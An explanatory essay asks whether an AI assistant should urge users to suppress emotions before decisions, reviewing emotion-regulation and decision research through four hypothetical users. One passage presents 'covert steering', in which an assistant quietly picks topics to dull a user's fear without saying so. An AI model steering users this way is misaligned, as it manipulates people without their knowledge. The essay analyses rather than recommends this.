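# Should an AI assistant ever urge a person to suppress emotions for better decisions?

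## What it means to urge someone to suppress an emotion

Psychologists use the term "emotion regulation" for anything a person does to change which emotions they have, how strong these are, or how they show. Suppression is one form of it, in which a person holds down a feeling, the signs of it, or the thought that sets it off. People have long urged one another to do this before hard decisions. They now also take hard decisions to AI assistants, conversational programs such as ChatGPT, which can urge the same thing. Whether an assistant ever should is partly a psychological question and partly an ethical one, and the answer may differ from case to case.

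After the stock market's worst week in years, an investor asks an AI assistant how to sell everything today, before prices fall further. The money is for a retirement fifteen years away.

An employee learns one afternoon that a promotion has gone to a colleague. At midnight the employee, who has no other job lined up, pastes a resignation email into the assistant and asks for a sharper last paragraph.

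A woman in a hospital corridor writes to an AI assistant that she is too frightened to think. Her father needs heart surgery that may kill him, he cannot make the decision himself, and the surgeon wants her answer within the hour.

A woman who is afraid of her partner asks the assistant to help her stop feeling afraid, so that she can decide with a clear head whether to stay.

Only the daughter asks for the feeling to go away. With the investor and the employee, the assistant would have to raise the subject. Unlike the employee, the daughter can't wait until morning.

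AI assistants have told users to calm down. In March 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced a new version of its most-used model with fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath." In the announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI conceded that the previous version could come across as overbearing or as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". In one of its examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and the older model begins by assuring them that they are "not broken". According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users complained on Reddit that they felt "infantilized" when they only wanted information and ChatGPT assumed they were panicking. Some cancelled their subscriptions. These complaints are about tone and don't show whether the advice led anyone to make better or worse decisions.

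### Where a person can step in

"Calm down" can be a request for several different things, and knowing how an emotion arises helps to tell them apart. *Controlling unwanted memories* (Bachfischer and Harris, 2025) counts thousands of studies of emotion regulation over the past quarter-century, most of them based on the process model of the Stanford psychologist James Gross.

The model starts with a sequence in which something happens (the situation), the person notices part of it (attention), interprets it (appraisal), and reacts in feeling, body and behaviour (response). *Emotion Regulation in Schema Therapy and Dialectical Behavior Therapy* illustrates this with an employee whose boss criticises them. The employee focuses on the boss's angry eyes, thinks "I am going to get fired", flushes, looks down and apologises. The apology may soften the boss, creating a new situation that starts the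 sequence again.

A person can regulate an emotion at five points. Gross (2002), in *Emotion regulation*, illustrates most of them with a student who has a big exam the next day. The student uses situation selection by choosing dinner with a funny friend over a last-minute study session with nervous classmates, and situation modification by asking to talk about something else if the friend brings up the exam. Attentional deployment means choosing what to focus on, as when someone counts ceiling tiles during a conversation that has turned upsetting. Cognitive change means changing how one interprets the situation. The student thinks "it's only a test" instead of treating the exam as a measure of their worth. Response modulation comes last, once the emotion is there, as when the student fails the exam and hides the embarrassment. Taking a drug such as a beta blocker, which slows a racing heart,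 is also response modulation.

Gross calls every strategy up to and including cognitive change "antecedent-focused" because it acts before the emotional response has fully developed. He calls response modulation "response-focused". Cutuli (2014) explains in *Cognitive reappraisal and expressive suppression strategies role in the emotion regulation* that the timing should matter because a new interpretation can alter the whole course of an emotion, whereas a person who hides a reaction has to keep hiding it for as long as it keeps arising, and that effort has its own drawbacks.

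The stages follow only a rough order. *Cognitive strategies to regulate emotions* reports that a brain signal that tracks emotional reactions began to weaken about 300 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared when people distracted themselves, but only after about 1,500 milliseconds when they reinterpreted it. The processes can also run in parallel, and people switch between them. An assistant gets involved much later. When the employee pastes in the email, the anger is already hours old, so a new interpretation can't prevent it and can only affect how the employee reacts when rereading the draft.

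Gross later extended the model to include the decision whether to regulate an emotion at all. Bachfischer and Harris describe three steps in the extended version: a person judges whether the emotion needs changing, picks a strategy, and carries it out. The person can go wrong at any step. An assistant that writes "calm down" makes the first judgement for the employee without suggesting a strategy.

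In this framework, regulation can mean increasing an emotion as well as reducing it, as when people work themselves up on purpose. The framework also doesn't treat regulation as good in itself. Gross points out that the strategies that let medical staff operate on a patient may also dull a torturer's distress at the victim's pain.

### Eight things an assistant could ask for

People use "suppressing a feeling" to describe several different acts. *The Boomerang Effect of Suppression of Emotional Expression*, an article on dating violence among young people, cites a meta-analysis that treats suppressing expression, experience and thoughts as different strategies with different results. In Gross's model, hiding an emotion and trying not to feel it are both response modulation, while Bachfischer and Harris place thought suppression earlier, under attention.

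Applied to the midnight email, the three kinds of suppression and their main alternatives look like this:

| Strategy | What the person does | Where it acts | What the assistant might write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressive suppression | Hides the outward signs of an emotion while still feeling it | Response | "Don't let your manager see that you're angry." |
| Experiential suppression | Tries not to feel an emotion that has already arisen | Response | "Stop being angry about this." |
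| Thought suppression | Tries to keep the upsetting thought or memory out of mind | Attention | "Don't think about the promotion again tonight." |
| Distraction | Turns attention to something else | Attention | "Let's leave this for a bit. What are you reading at the moment?" |
| Reappraisal | Changes how they interpret the situation, so that it provokes a different emotion | Appraisal | "They may have gone by length of service, and that says little about your work." |
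| Affect labelling | Puts the feeling into words | Attention and appraisal, roughly | "What would you call this? Anger, humiliation, something else?" |
| Acceptance | Lets the feeling be present without fighting it or acting on it | Response, which the person leaves alone | "You can be furious tonight. You don't have to do anything about it." |
| Delay | Postpones the decision or action, with no attempt to change the feeling | The action, not the emotion | "Save it as a draft and decide at nine tomorrow." |

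Gross did not draw up his five families with affect labelling or acceptance in mind, so their placements are less firm than the others. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology* (2010), a review of 114 studies, lists acceptance as a strategy separate from both suppression and reappraisal. Acceptance seems to fit best at the response stage, as the opposite of suppression, because the employee is already angry and neither fights the anger nor acts on it. Affect labelling belongs to two stages, because naming a feeling directs attention to it and also involves deciding what it is.

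Delay differs from the other advice because it does not depend on a change in emotion. The employee may well be less angry at nine in the morning, but could also save the draft, stay furious all night and still have followed the advice completely. Strictly speaking, delay is emotion regulation only if the person waits in order to cool off.

Thought suppression is easy to confuse with distraction, since both keep the promotion out of mind. Psychologists separate them with a laboratory task called Think/No-Think. Participants learn pairs of words. Later they see one word of a pair and must keep looking at it while stopping the other from entering their awareness. This is a pure form of suppression because they are given nothing else to think about. If a participant calls up a different memory to block the unwanted one, researchers call this thought substitution, which is much closer to what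 the assistant proposes when it asks about a book.

Reappraisal can be confused with suppression because the two can have the same aim. In one experiment, Gross showed people a film of an arm amputation. He told one group to hide their reactions and another, the reappraisal group, to think about the film in a way that made them feel nothing. Most people outside psychology would probably say that both groups were suppressing their emotions. In the technical sense, only the first group was, and findings about one instruction do not apply to the other.

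*Trait emotion regulation similarity and well-being*, a study that asked people about their habits, gives two everyday examples of expressive suppression, biting your tongue after an insult and keeping a poker face over an unbeatable hand. In writing, though, an assistant can hide the emotion for the user. Suppose the employee asks for a sharper last paragraph and gets back a courteous one. The anger no longer shows in the email, but the employee is as angry as before and still sends the resignation at midnight. If the mistake was deciding to resign, the courteous wording does not correct it.

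### How hard to press

The other half of the question is the urging. McRae and Gross (2020), in *Emotion Regulation*, define the field as covering attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others", so an assistant that tries to settle an angry user falls within it. But the same strategy can reach the user with very different force. Take the investor, and suppose the assistant has experiential suppression in mind:

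- Informing supplies a fact and leaves its use to the person. "Fear can make a risk look bigger than it is."
- Offering makes help available if the person wants it. "If you'd like, I can help you put the fear aside before we look at the numbers."
- Recommending states what the assistant thinks the person should do. "I'd put the fear aside before deciding whether to sell."
- Urging presses for it openly. "Please, you really must put this fear aside before you touch that account."
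- Covert steering pursues the same result without disclosing the aim. "Let's start with the funds that held up best this week."

The last sentence is covert, though it looks harmless, because the assistant picked the topic to dull the investor's fear and has not said so. Urging is done openly. It is stronger than a recommendation because the speaker keeps pushing, but it is not an order, because the investor can still refuse and can fairly expect to hear reasons.

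Doctors also choose how hard to press whenever they recommend a treatment. *Treatment Recommendations as Actions* (Stivers, Heritage and colleagues, 2017) sorts 697 recommendations of new medication, from recorded primary care visits in the United States and England, by how much the wording left to the patient. The most forceful recommendations, called pronouncements, present the decision as already made, as in "I'm going to start you on Bactrim". A suggestion such as "You could try Claritin for that" leaves the decision with the patient. Pronouncements made up 65% of the American recommendations and 29% of the British ones, and the gap remained after accounting for the type of drug and whether the illness was acute or chronic. So how hard a doctor presses depends partly on custom, which could be different, and not only on the medicine.

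Patients resisted 11% of pronouncements and 13% of suggestions, a small difference for such a large change in wording. Stivers and colleagues caution that doctors may save pronouncements for occasions when they expect no argument, which could lower the first figure. Still, patients can refuse even a decision that the doctor presents as final. Someone who urges, unlike someone who makes a pronouncement, acknowledges that the choice is still open. "Stop. Take a breath." is closer to a pronouncement than to urging because it includes no reason and isn't phrased as a request.

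At the mild end, the categories overlap. *Deferring the Decision Point Treatment Assertions in Neurology Outpatient Consultations* examines remarks in which a neurologist mentions a treatment's benefit without telling the patient to take it. Patients can hear such a remark as plain information or as a cautious recommendation. The investor could also hear the remark about fear and risk either way, and could reasonably take it to mean "you are frightened, so stop". An assistant therefore can't be sure that a remark it meant only as information won't be taken as advice.

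### The argument for urging

With the terms in place, the case for urging suppression comes down to four premises:

1. The emotion is making this decision worse.
2. Suppressing it would make the decision better at an acceptable cost.
3. The assistant can tell that this is so.
4. Urging is a permissible way to bring it about.

If all four premises are true in a given conversation, the assistant may urge the person to suppress the emotion and has a good reason to do so. One realistic case in which they all hold is enough to show that an assistant should *sometimes* do this. To justify doing it habitually, one must also show that the assistant can distinguish such cases from others that look the same on the screen.

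Premise 1 requires comparing the person's decision with the one they would have made without the emotion. Showing that the investor is frightened, or that the sale turns out badly, isn't enough to establish it. Selling might be sensible for someone who needs the cash next month, frightened or not. It may also matter whether the fear comes from the market fall or from something else, such as a row at home that morning.

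Premise 2 is only about suppression, not the other items on the list. If waiting a night would save the employee from a bad resignation, that supports delay but neither supports nor weakens premise 2. The premise also needs to specify the kind of suppression, because hiding anger, not feeling it and not thinking about the promotion could each affect the decision and the employee differently. The downsides include the strain of suppressing an emotion, and some people, like the daughter in the corridor, may have little energy to spare for it.

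Premise 3 concerns what the assistant knows. It usually has a few typed sentences to go on. The daughter says she is too frightened to think, so the assistant at least has her own report. The investor mentions no feeling and might want to sell today because of panic, a plan made months ago, or a tax bill.

Premise 4 can be false even if the others are true, because a form of pressure can work and still be wrong. It can also be false for urging but true for something weaker. Perhaps the assistant may offer the employee help with the anger but not insist on it. The woman who is afraid of her partner asked for the suppression herself, so the worry about unwanted pressure applies less to her. In her case, the doubt is about premise 1 and whether her fear is making the decision worse at all.

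## What suppression does to the person who suppresses

Premise 2 in the argument for urging suppression requires that suppressing the emotion improves the decision without harming the person too much. Psychologists have studied the harm for more than thirty years by asking volunteers to hide a feeling, stop feeling it or stop thinking about its cause, and then measuring the effects on their mood, body, memory or conversations.

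Most of this work concerns expressive suppression, or hiding an emotion. An assistant that tells the investor to put the fear aside isn't asking them to hide it, since it can't see them. The drawbacks of hiding an emotion therefore apply most directly when the user has to face another person, such as a manager or a surgeon.

### The feeling and the body

*Antecedent- and Response-Focused Emotion Regulation* (Gross, 1998) gave the full results of the amputation-film experiment. Gross assigned 120 students in equal numbers to hide their reactions, to reappraise the film by concentrating on the technical side of the operation, or to just watch. The students rated their own disgust from 0 to 8, sensors recorded their bodily reactions, and four coders who did not know the instructions rated their faces on video.

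The students who hid their reactions did it well. Their visible disgust rose by 0.35 points on the coders' ratings, compared with 2.30 points among those who just watched. But they felt as disgusted as the watchers did, whereas the reappraisal group felt less disgust. Hiding the reaction also put more strain on the body. The suppressors sweated more than the watchers, and the blood vessels in their fingers narrowed more, which weakened the pulse there almost twice as much. Both are signs that the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action, is working harder. Their heart rates were no different from the watchers'. The reappraisal group didn't show this extra strain, but their bodies were no calmer than the watchers'.

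The body seems to work harder only when a person blocks a strong urge to react, not whenever they keep still. Gross describes an earlier experiment with Robert Levenson in which people who held back yawns and lip-biting during a neutral film showed no extra arousal. Gross and Levenson also found that hiding amusement makes people feel less amused, but hiding disgust or sadness doesn't lessen those feelings. If the same is true of anger, an employee who keeps a straight face in front of the manager will be just as angry, and one who does so all day may enjoy the good moments less.

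It is unclear how much the bodily strain matters. Doctors have long suspected that years of bottled-up anger raise blood pressure, but experiments showing that blood vessels narrow for a minute can't establish that. Even the short-term effect is less reliable than the first experiments implied. Across 78 studies, the average effects of suppression and reappraisal on sweating, heart rate and similar measures were small and varied widely. When people suppressed negative emotions, their heart rates rose in some experiments, fell in others and stayed the same in Gross's.

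### Memory and thinking

Hiding a feeling takes attention, which leaves less for everything else. In 2000 Jane Richards and Gross published three linked studies of this. In the first, volunteers watched a film clip in which a husband confesses to an affair and the couple fight in front of their crying child. The researchers told half of them to hide their reactions. In a surprise test afterwards, these people remembered fewer details of what they had seen and heard than the others, and were less confident in their answers.

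In the second study, volunteers looked at slides of injured people while hearing each person's name, occupation and injury. The suppressors later recalled less of the spoken information than people who had simply watched, but recognised the slides equally well. Their recall was as poor for mild slides as for upsetting ones, so the effort of monitoring oneself seems to matter more than the strength of the emotion. Gross suspects that people silently give themselves instructions such as "I need to keep my face still", and that these compete with the words they are hearing. People who viewed the slides with a doctor's detachment showed no loss. According to Penn State's *Chapter 14*, a textbook chapter on emotion regulation, they recognised the slides better than the control group did.

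For the daughter in the hospital corridor, this may be the most serious harm. The surgeon is about to explain aloud the risks, the alternatives and what happens if she refuses, and she will need all of it within the hour. If she spends the conversation trying to look composed, she may miss some of it.

Whether suppression also makes people worse at solving problems is less clear. In *The influence of emotion regulation on convergent thinking under different cognitive loads*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Chinese students puzzles in which they had to find one character that forms a word with each of three others. Before each puzzle, the students read a sentence meant to make them angry or anxious, and hid the emotion, reinterpreted the situation or just read. They did this while holding a two-digit or eight-digit number in memory. The suppressors scored no worse than the others under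 either load. With the short number, they were also about 1.9 seconds faster than the students who just read and 2.5 seconds faster than those who reinterpreted the situation. With the long number, the students who reinterpreted were instead faster than those who just read, by 2.3 seconds.

This apparently good result for suppression comes from a design that favours it in two ways. The upsetting sentence disappeared before the puzzle appeared, so the students may no longer have been suppressing anything while they worked. Zhao and colleagues also excluded everyone who made four or more errors in recalling the long number, which removed eight of the 31 suppressors, three of the 32 reappraisers and three of the 29 controls. With groups this small, the difference may be chance. We would also expect it if suppression used up memory, in which case the analysis excluded the people suppression had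 affected most.

### The person on the other side of the conversation

Butler, Egloff and colleagues (2003), in *The Social Consequences of Expressive Suppression*, studied how suppression affects the person on the other side of a conversation. Pairs of women who had never met watched an upsetting film and then talked about it. In some pairs, one woman was secretly told to hide her emotions. Communication suffered, and her partner's blood pressure rose more than it did in women whose partners acted naturally or reappraised. In a second study, suppression raised both women's blood pressure, made the suppressor feel worse and left the pair with less rapport and less interest in becoming friends.

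Nobody in Gross's film experiment felt worse for hiding disgust. Hiding emotion may be harder in a live conversation because the other person keeps saying things that call for a new reaction. The other person also has a reason to react badly, since someone who shows no pleasure and responds to nothing is unpleasant company.

The effect on blood pressure has not appeared in every experiment. Penn State describes a similar one from 2014, in which pairs of women discussed a 16-minute war documentary and the groups did not differ on any bodily measure. The loss of warmth did appear again, as suppressors and their partners spent less time showing positive emotion than the other women.

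The evidence is thinner for people who already know each other. In *Emotion regulation in romantic relationships*, Richards, Butler and Gross had couples discuss a recent conflict and then write down everything they could remember that either of them had said. Partners who hid their feelings remembered less than partners who reappraised. But before the talk the reappraisers had listed good things about the relationship, while the suppressors had listed the issues in dispute, so the two groups started with different things on their minds. The control group also listed the issues, which makes it a fairer comparison. The suppressors' memory for what was said was not reliably worse than the control group's, and they remembered more of the emotional moments.

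An employee who has to sit through a ten-minute meeting about the promotion might reasonably accept these effects of suppression, because losing a little rapport with the manager is better than getting into a shouting match.

### What the pooled results add

Single experiments can mislead. *Dealing with feeling* (Webb, Miles and Sheeran, 2012) combined 306 comparisons between strategies or between a strategy and a control condition. It reports the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation). By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. In the figures Penn State reproduces from the analysis, a positive number means the emotion changed in the direction people wanted.

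| What people changed | Effect on the feeling | Effect on the body | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their attention | None reliable | None reliable | None reliable |
| Their interpretation (mostly reappraisal) | 0.45 | None reliable | 0.55 |
| Their response (including suppression) | None reliable | −0.19 | 0.90 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.45 means the average person who reinterpreted the situation got more relief than about 67% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The 0.90 for behaviour puts the average person in the bottom row ahead of about 82%, so people are very good at controlling what others see. The −0.19 is a small effect in the wrong direction, meaning the average person's body was more agitated than about 58% of the comparison group. The row for attention is hard to interpret because it mixes people who turned away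 from the upsetting thing with people who concentrated on it.

The bottom row also mixes strategies, because Webb's team grouped hiding an emotion with trying not to feel it and trying not to think about the event. When they analysed the three separately, hiding the emotion worked, largely because it changes behaviour, while the other two had no reliable benefit. An assistant that writes "stop being angry about this" is therefore unlikely to help, since hiding the emotion is the only one of the three that people can do well on request.

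A later, smaller analysis also found that hiding an emotion barely changed how people felt. Brady (2018), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of age-related differences in instructed emotion regulation success*, pooled 11 studies that compared young and older adults. The effect on feelings was 0.04 in young adults and 0.10 in older adults, on a scale very close to Cohen's *d*.

Watching a film in a laboratory is very different from watching a pension fund fall, and critics questioned whether Webb's averages were accurate and general enough. Miles, Sheeran and Webb, in *Meta-analytic estimates predict the effectiveness of emotion regulation strategies*, replied that the critics had misunderstood which studies the analysis included and disagreed with defensible choices of method. Even if the averages hold outside the laboratory, they only measure whether an emotion changed. The strategy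 that most reduces a woman's fear of her partner may also do her the most harm. Gross warned in 1998 that an unrealistic reappraisal could lead someone to overlook "abusive tendencies in a partner", and that the harm of losing the impulse to leave would then outweigh the relief.

### Why a suppressed thought comes back

Thought suppression's reputation for backfiring goes back to a 1987 experiment by Daniel Wegner and colleagues. They asked people to say aloud whatever came into their heads for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell whenever they did. People rang the bell repeatedly. When they were then asked to think of white bears, they did so more often than people who had been free to think of them from the start. This later increase is called the rebound.

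Wegner's explanation, set out in full in 1994, is that suppression involves two mental processes: an effortful search for something else to think about, and a background check for the forbidden thought that takes almost no effort. To check for white bears, the mind has to keep the idea of them ready. As long as the person has energy to spare, the search keeps the thought out. When the person is tired, stressed or busy, the search weakens while the checking continues, and the thought gets through more easily than if the person had never tried to block it. This is the position of a tired employee who reads "Don't think about the promotion again tonight" at midnight, and the message itself is another reminder of the promotion.

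Zulkayda Mamat and Michael Anderson challenged this view in *Improving mental health by training the suppression of unwanted thoughts* (2023). During the Covid-19 pandemic, they trained 120 adults in 16 countries online for three days. Participants named neutral events and events they feared might happen to them, and gave each a cue word. Half then practised blocking their fears and half blocking the neutral events, in a version of the Think/No-Think task that used the cue words as reminders.

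The suppressed fears became less vivid and less frightening, and they did not rebound. People who had practised suppressing them reported less anxiety and depression, and the improvement in depression was still present three months later. Those who were anxious by temperament or had symptoms of post-traumatic stress gained most, though one might have expected suppression to harm them.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Wegner's volunteers had to watch for the thought to ring the bell, and they had no practice and no method beyond the instruction itself. Mamat and Anderson's participants faced a specific reminder and learned, over many repetitions, to keep it from bringing the memory to mind. They didn't have to keep checking whether they had succeeded. Wegner's theory predicts that suppression fails only when the effortful process runs short of resources, and practice may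 well reduce the effort. Having a method also seems to help. In a second experiment, Wegner's team told people to think of a red Volkswagen whenever a white bear came to mind, and the rebound shrank.

Mamat and Anderson give good reason to doubt that suppressing a fear is harmful in itself, but they do not show that an assistant can get the same result by telling a frightened person to stop thinking about something. Their participants did three days of structured practice. They also worked on imagined future events with no decision due, whereas the investor can hardly keep the market out of mind while deciding whether to sell.

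### One evening or a lifetime

Much of the criticism of suppression comes from research on people who suppress habitually. Gross and John (2003) developed a questionnaire that asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I control my emotions by not expressing them". People who score high report fewer positive emotions, less social support, lower satisfaction with life and more depression. Their memory seems to be worse too. In Richards and Gross's third study, 76 people kept a diary for two weeks and later tried to recall the emotional episodes in it. The correlations between habitual suppression and recall were −0.27 and −0.33 on two questionnaires, so the habit accounted for roughly 7 to 11% of the differences in recall between people.

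None of this proves that the habit causes the trouble. Someone who is already depressed may have little to express, and someone with unsympathetic friends has good reason to keep quiet. Richards and Gross found that the link with memory remained after they accounted for how prone people were to negative emotions, which rules out one alternative. Seixas, Pignault and Houssemand (2021), in *Emotion Regulation Questionnaire-Adapted and Individual Differences in Emotion Regulation*, cite research that followed people over time and also linked suppression to weaker social ties. That helps establish which came first, but a third factor, such as a hostile home, could still cause both. Cutuli describes one way the habit could cause harm. People who constantly show something other than what they feel may come to see themselves as inauthentic and feel bad about it.

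Experiments assign people to suppress at random, so they can establish causes, but they last only minutes. Evidence about years of suppression comes from questionnaires, which can't establish causes. Questionnaire evidence shouldn't be used against a single piece of advice, because it doesn't show that hiding anger in one meeting brings on depression. *Emotion-regulation strategies across psychopathology*, for instance, combines 241 results on suppression and five other strategies, all concerning how people usually respond. The distinction between a single episode and a habit is harder to maintain when a person consults an assistant every day. If it recommends hiding their feelings after each quarrel and each bad meeting, episodes that each do little harm could become a habit.

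### When hiding a feeling is worth it

George Bonanno and colleagues argued in 2004 that the useful skill is being able both to show emotion and to hide it. They tested New York students who had started college around the time of the September 11 attacks. In the laboratory, the students exaggerated their emotional expressions on some trials, hid them on others and behaved normally on the rest. Those who were better at both exaggerating and hiding were less distressed by the end of their second year, even after Bonanno's team accounted for their distress at the start. Exaggerating emotions impaired memory, as hiding them did. The impairment may therefore come from managing one's expression in either direction, in which case telling someone to "let it all out" would not prevent it.

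The result is still a correlation, since nobody trained the students to be flexible. But it fits a wider pattern that Seixas and colleagues describe, in which no strategy, including reappraisal, is good or bad in every situation. When people are under stress they can't change, those who are good at reappraisal tend to be less depressed, but when they could change the situation, more reappraisal goes with more depression. If the employee can still appeal the promotion decision, a soothing reinterpretation could do more harm than a night of anger.

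The social harm of suppression also depends on culture. Butler, Lee and Gross (2007), in *Emotion regulation and culture*, repeated the conversation experiment with women in the United States who held different cultural values. When women with Western European values suppressed, they became less responsive and more hostile, and their partners thought worse of them. These effects were smaller for women who held more Asian values. Likewise, Cutuli reports that the link between habitual suppression and poor mental health is stronger in Western cultures than in Eastern ones. Where people expect restraint, hiding emotion may seem considerate, and people may have had more practice at it.

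Power matters as well as custom. Black Americans appear to hide their emotions more often than white Americans do, and researchers suggest that some do so to get through discrimination and to keep racially charged conflicts from escalating. For someone in that position, showing anger can have far worse consequences than a little lost rapport. Similarly, the woman who is afraid of her partner might be safer if she hides her fear from him this evening, and she can do that while still feeling it.

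## When emotions help a decision and when they distort it

If an emotion is helping someone decide, there is no reason to suppress it, even if doing so would be easy. Premise 1 of the argument for urging suppression is that the emotion makes the decision worse, so testing that premise requires some idea of what makes a decision worse.

### What counts as a better decision

One decision can be better than another in at least four ways. It may have a better outcome, fit more closely with what the person values, or leave them with less regret. It may also come from a sounder process, in which the person considered the facts that mattered and weighed them sensibly given what they could know at the time.

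The same emotion can improve a decision by some of these standards and make it worse by others. Suppose the investor sells everything in a panic, without looking at the tax bill or deciding when to buy again. Prices fall by another fifth, the investor happens to buy back near the bottom, and the pension ends up larger than if the money had stayed invested. The outcome is good, and the investor regrets nothing. But the process was poor, because the investor had no reason to think that prices would keep falling. The sale also conflicted with the investor's values, if they have always wanted a steady pension that doesn't depend on guessing the market.

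When a person asks for advice, an assistant can ask about their decision process and values, but it can't observe the outcome or any regret yet. Many experiments on emotion measure how much money people win, which is an outcome, or how much risk they take, which is none of these four. A frightened person who takes fewer risks may be deciding better or worse, depending on the risks.

### Where the emotion comes from

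Psychologists call an emotion integral if the decision itself causes it, and incidental if it carries over from something else. *Emotion and Decision Making* (Lerner, Li and colleagues, 2014), a review of 35 years of research, gives the example of a person choosing between investments. Fear of losing the money is integral, while fear of a speech the person has to give is incidental. The review treats the fear of loss as defensible to consider and the fear of the speech as irrelevant, because the speech has no bearing on which investment is better.

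Emotions unrelated to a decision can still affect it, usually without the person noticing. Economists found that stock markets in 26 countries tended to do better on sunny days, and that returns dropped when a country's football team went out of the World Cup. In experiments that Lerner and colleagues describe, sad volunteers accepted 13% to 34% less money than others to get it immediately instead of waiting three months.

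An emotion's source is a better guide than its strength to whether it helps a decision. The daughter in the hospital corridor may be more frightened than the investor has ever been, but her fear is relevant to her decision because the operation could kill her father. Mild irritation left over from a traffic jam is no reason to accept or refuse a salary, so any influence it has is a mistake. Strength matters when an emotion is so overwhelming that the person can't wait or think about anything else. If the daughter is in that state, her fear is still relevant, but she can't take in what the surgeon tells her.

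Integral emotions concern the right thing, but they can mislead too when they are out of proportion to it. Someone who is afraid of flying may decide to drive, although driving the same distance is much more likely to kill them. Knowing that an emotion is integral therefore doesn't settle premise 1. One still has to show that the emotion exaggerates or misses something, whereas any influence an incidental emotion has on the decision is a distortion.

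This makes the experiments harder to apply to people who consult an assistant. Researchers often study incidental emotions because they can randomly choose which volunteers to frighten or anger, then give everyone the same unrelated choice. The feelings of the investor, the employee, the daughter and the woman who is afraid of her partner are all at least partly integral. Even the employee's anger is relevant to the resignation, since being passed over for promotion is a reason to consider leaving.

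### Bodily signals and the Iowa Gambling Task

Some of the best-known evidence that people need emotion to decide well comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with injuries to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low at the front of the brain that helps combine emotion with thought. These patients felt less emotion and made worse decisions, and simple changes in their thinking could not explain why.

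Damasio's explanation was the somatic marker hypothesis. When a choice turns out badly, the body reacts, for instance by sweating, and the brain links that reaction to the choice. When the person considers the same choice again, some of the reaction returns and steers them away from it, possibly before they know why. Under this hypothesis, the injury breaks the link, so a patient may understand that a choice is risky without feeling anything that would stop them.

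Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues designed the Iowa Gambling Task in 1994 to test the idea. A player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins play money, but some also carry a loss. The player has to discover the pattern by drawing.

| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in the first ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (bad) | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
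| B (bad) | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C (good) | $50 | Five of $50 | +$250 |
| D (good) | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players first preferred the bad decks, which pay twice as much per card, but gradually moved to the good ones. The patients kept drawing from the bad decks. In 1997 Bechara's team reported that healthy players sweated more just before drawing from a bad deck, and that they started favoring the good decks before they could say which ones were bad.

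Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged the claim that players chose well without knowing why. The 1997 team had paused the game at intervals and asked players to say all they knew and how they felt about it. Players may not mention tentative ideas when asked such broad questions. Maia and McClelland paused the game at the same points, but had 20 students rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the one they would pick if they had to stay with it. At every pause, most students could identify one of the two decks that had paid them best so far, and they identified it more reliably than they chose it. Those who chose well nearly always knew enough to justify their choice. As Maia and McClelland acknowledge, this doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided the players, but it does mean that their choices can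 be explained without unconscious bodily signals.

They also explained the patients' losses differently. Deck B pays $100 a card with no loss until the ninth card, which costs $1,250, so a player has to give up on a deck that has looked excellent. Patients with this injury have trouble changing their behaviour when the rewards change, even if they can report the change correctly. When Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reordered the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start, the patients did about as well as healthy people.

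In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied that bodily signals could let people give up on a deck by acting as a stop signal after bad losses. They also argued that emotion may help people act on what they know, which would explain why people who know the best deck don't always choose it.

The dispute remains open, but direct evidence for the signals is weak. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (Fernie and Tunney, 2013) tracked players' sweating and knowledge, and found that their choices improved after they gained knowledge, not after their sweating began to differ between good and bad decks. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* (Wright and Rakow, 2023) used a simpler game in which the better of two options changed without warning.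 In two experiments with 36 people each, sweating before a choice did not reliably predict whether the choice was good. The samples were small, and Wright and Rakow call for much larger ones. They also cite a search of 3,999 articles mentioning the Iowa task, which found only 20 studies that tested the hypothesis by measuring healthy people's sweating before they chose.

Healthy players aren't very good at the game either. Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, counted the cards that the students drew from each deck. Those who answered the original open questions took 27 of their 100 cards from deck B, which has frequent wins and a rare, ruinous loss. That was almost twice as many as they took from deck A. Those who answered the more detailed questions still took 22 from deck B, so intact emotions did not reliably keep people away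 from it.

The Iowa task therefore gives only modest support to the idea that emotion improves decisions. It is also a poor test of what would happen if the investor suppressed their fear for an hour. Damasio's patients had permanent injuries that affected more than their feelings, whereas people who suppress an emotion usually still feel it.

### Why some patients invested better

*Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion* (2005), by Shiv, Loewenstein, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, describes a game in which such patients did better than healthy people. The study tested 15 patients with damage to brain areas involved in emotion, seven with damage elsewhere, and 19 healthy people. Each started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In every round, the player could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss. The player lost the dollar on heads and received $2.50 on tails.

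A bet therefore returned $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping the money. Someone who bet every time would finish with $25 on average. They needed eight wins in 20 tosses to get back the original $20, and had only about a 13% chance of falling short. A player who wanted as much money as possible and could tolerate that risk should have bet every time.

| Group | Rounds in which they bet | Bet after a loss | Bet after a win | Average final total |
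|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to emotional areas | 83.7% | 85.2% | 84.0% | $25.70 |
| Healthy | 57.6% | 40.5% | 61.7% | $22.80 |
| Damage elsewhere | 60.7% | 37.1% | 75.0% | $20.07 |

The totals exaggerate the differences in skill. Given how often each group bet, their expected totals were about $24.20, $22.90 and $23.00, so the emotionally impaired patients were somewhat lucky and the other patients were unlucky. How often they bet is better evidence of how well they decided. All three groups began by betting often, but the healthy players and the patients with other damage bet less often as the game went on, especially after losses.

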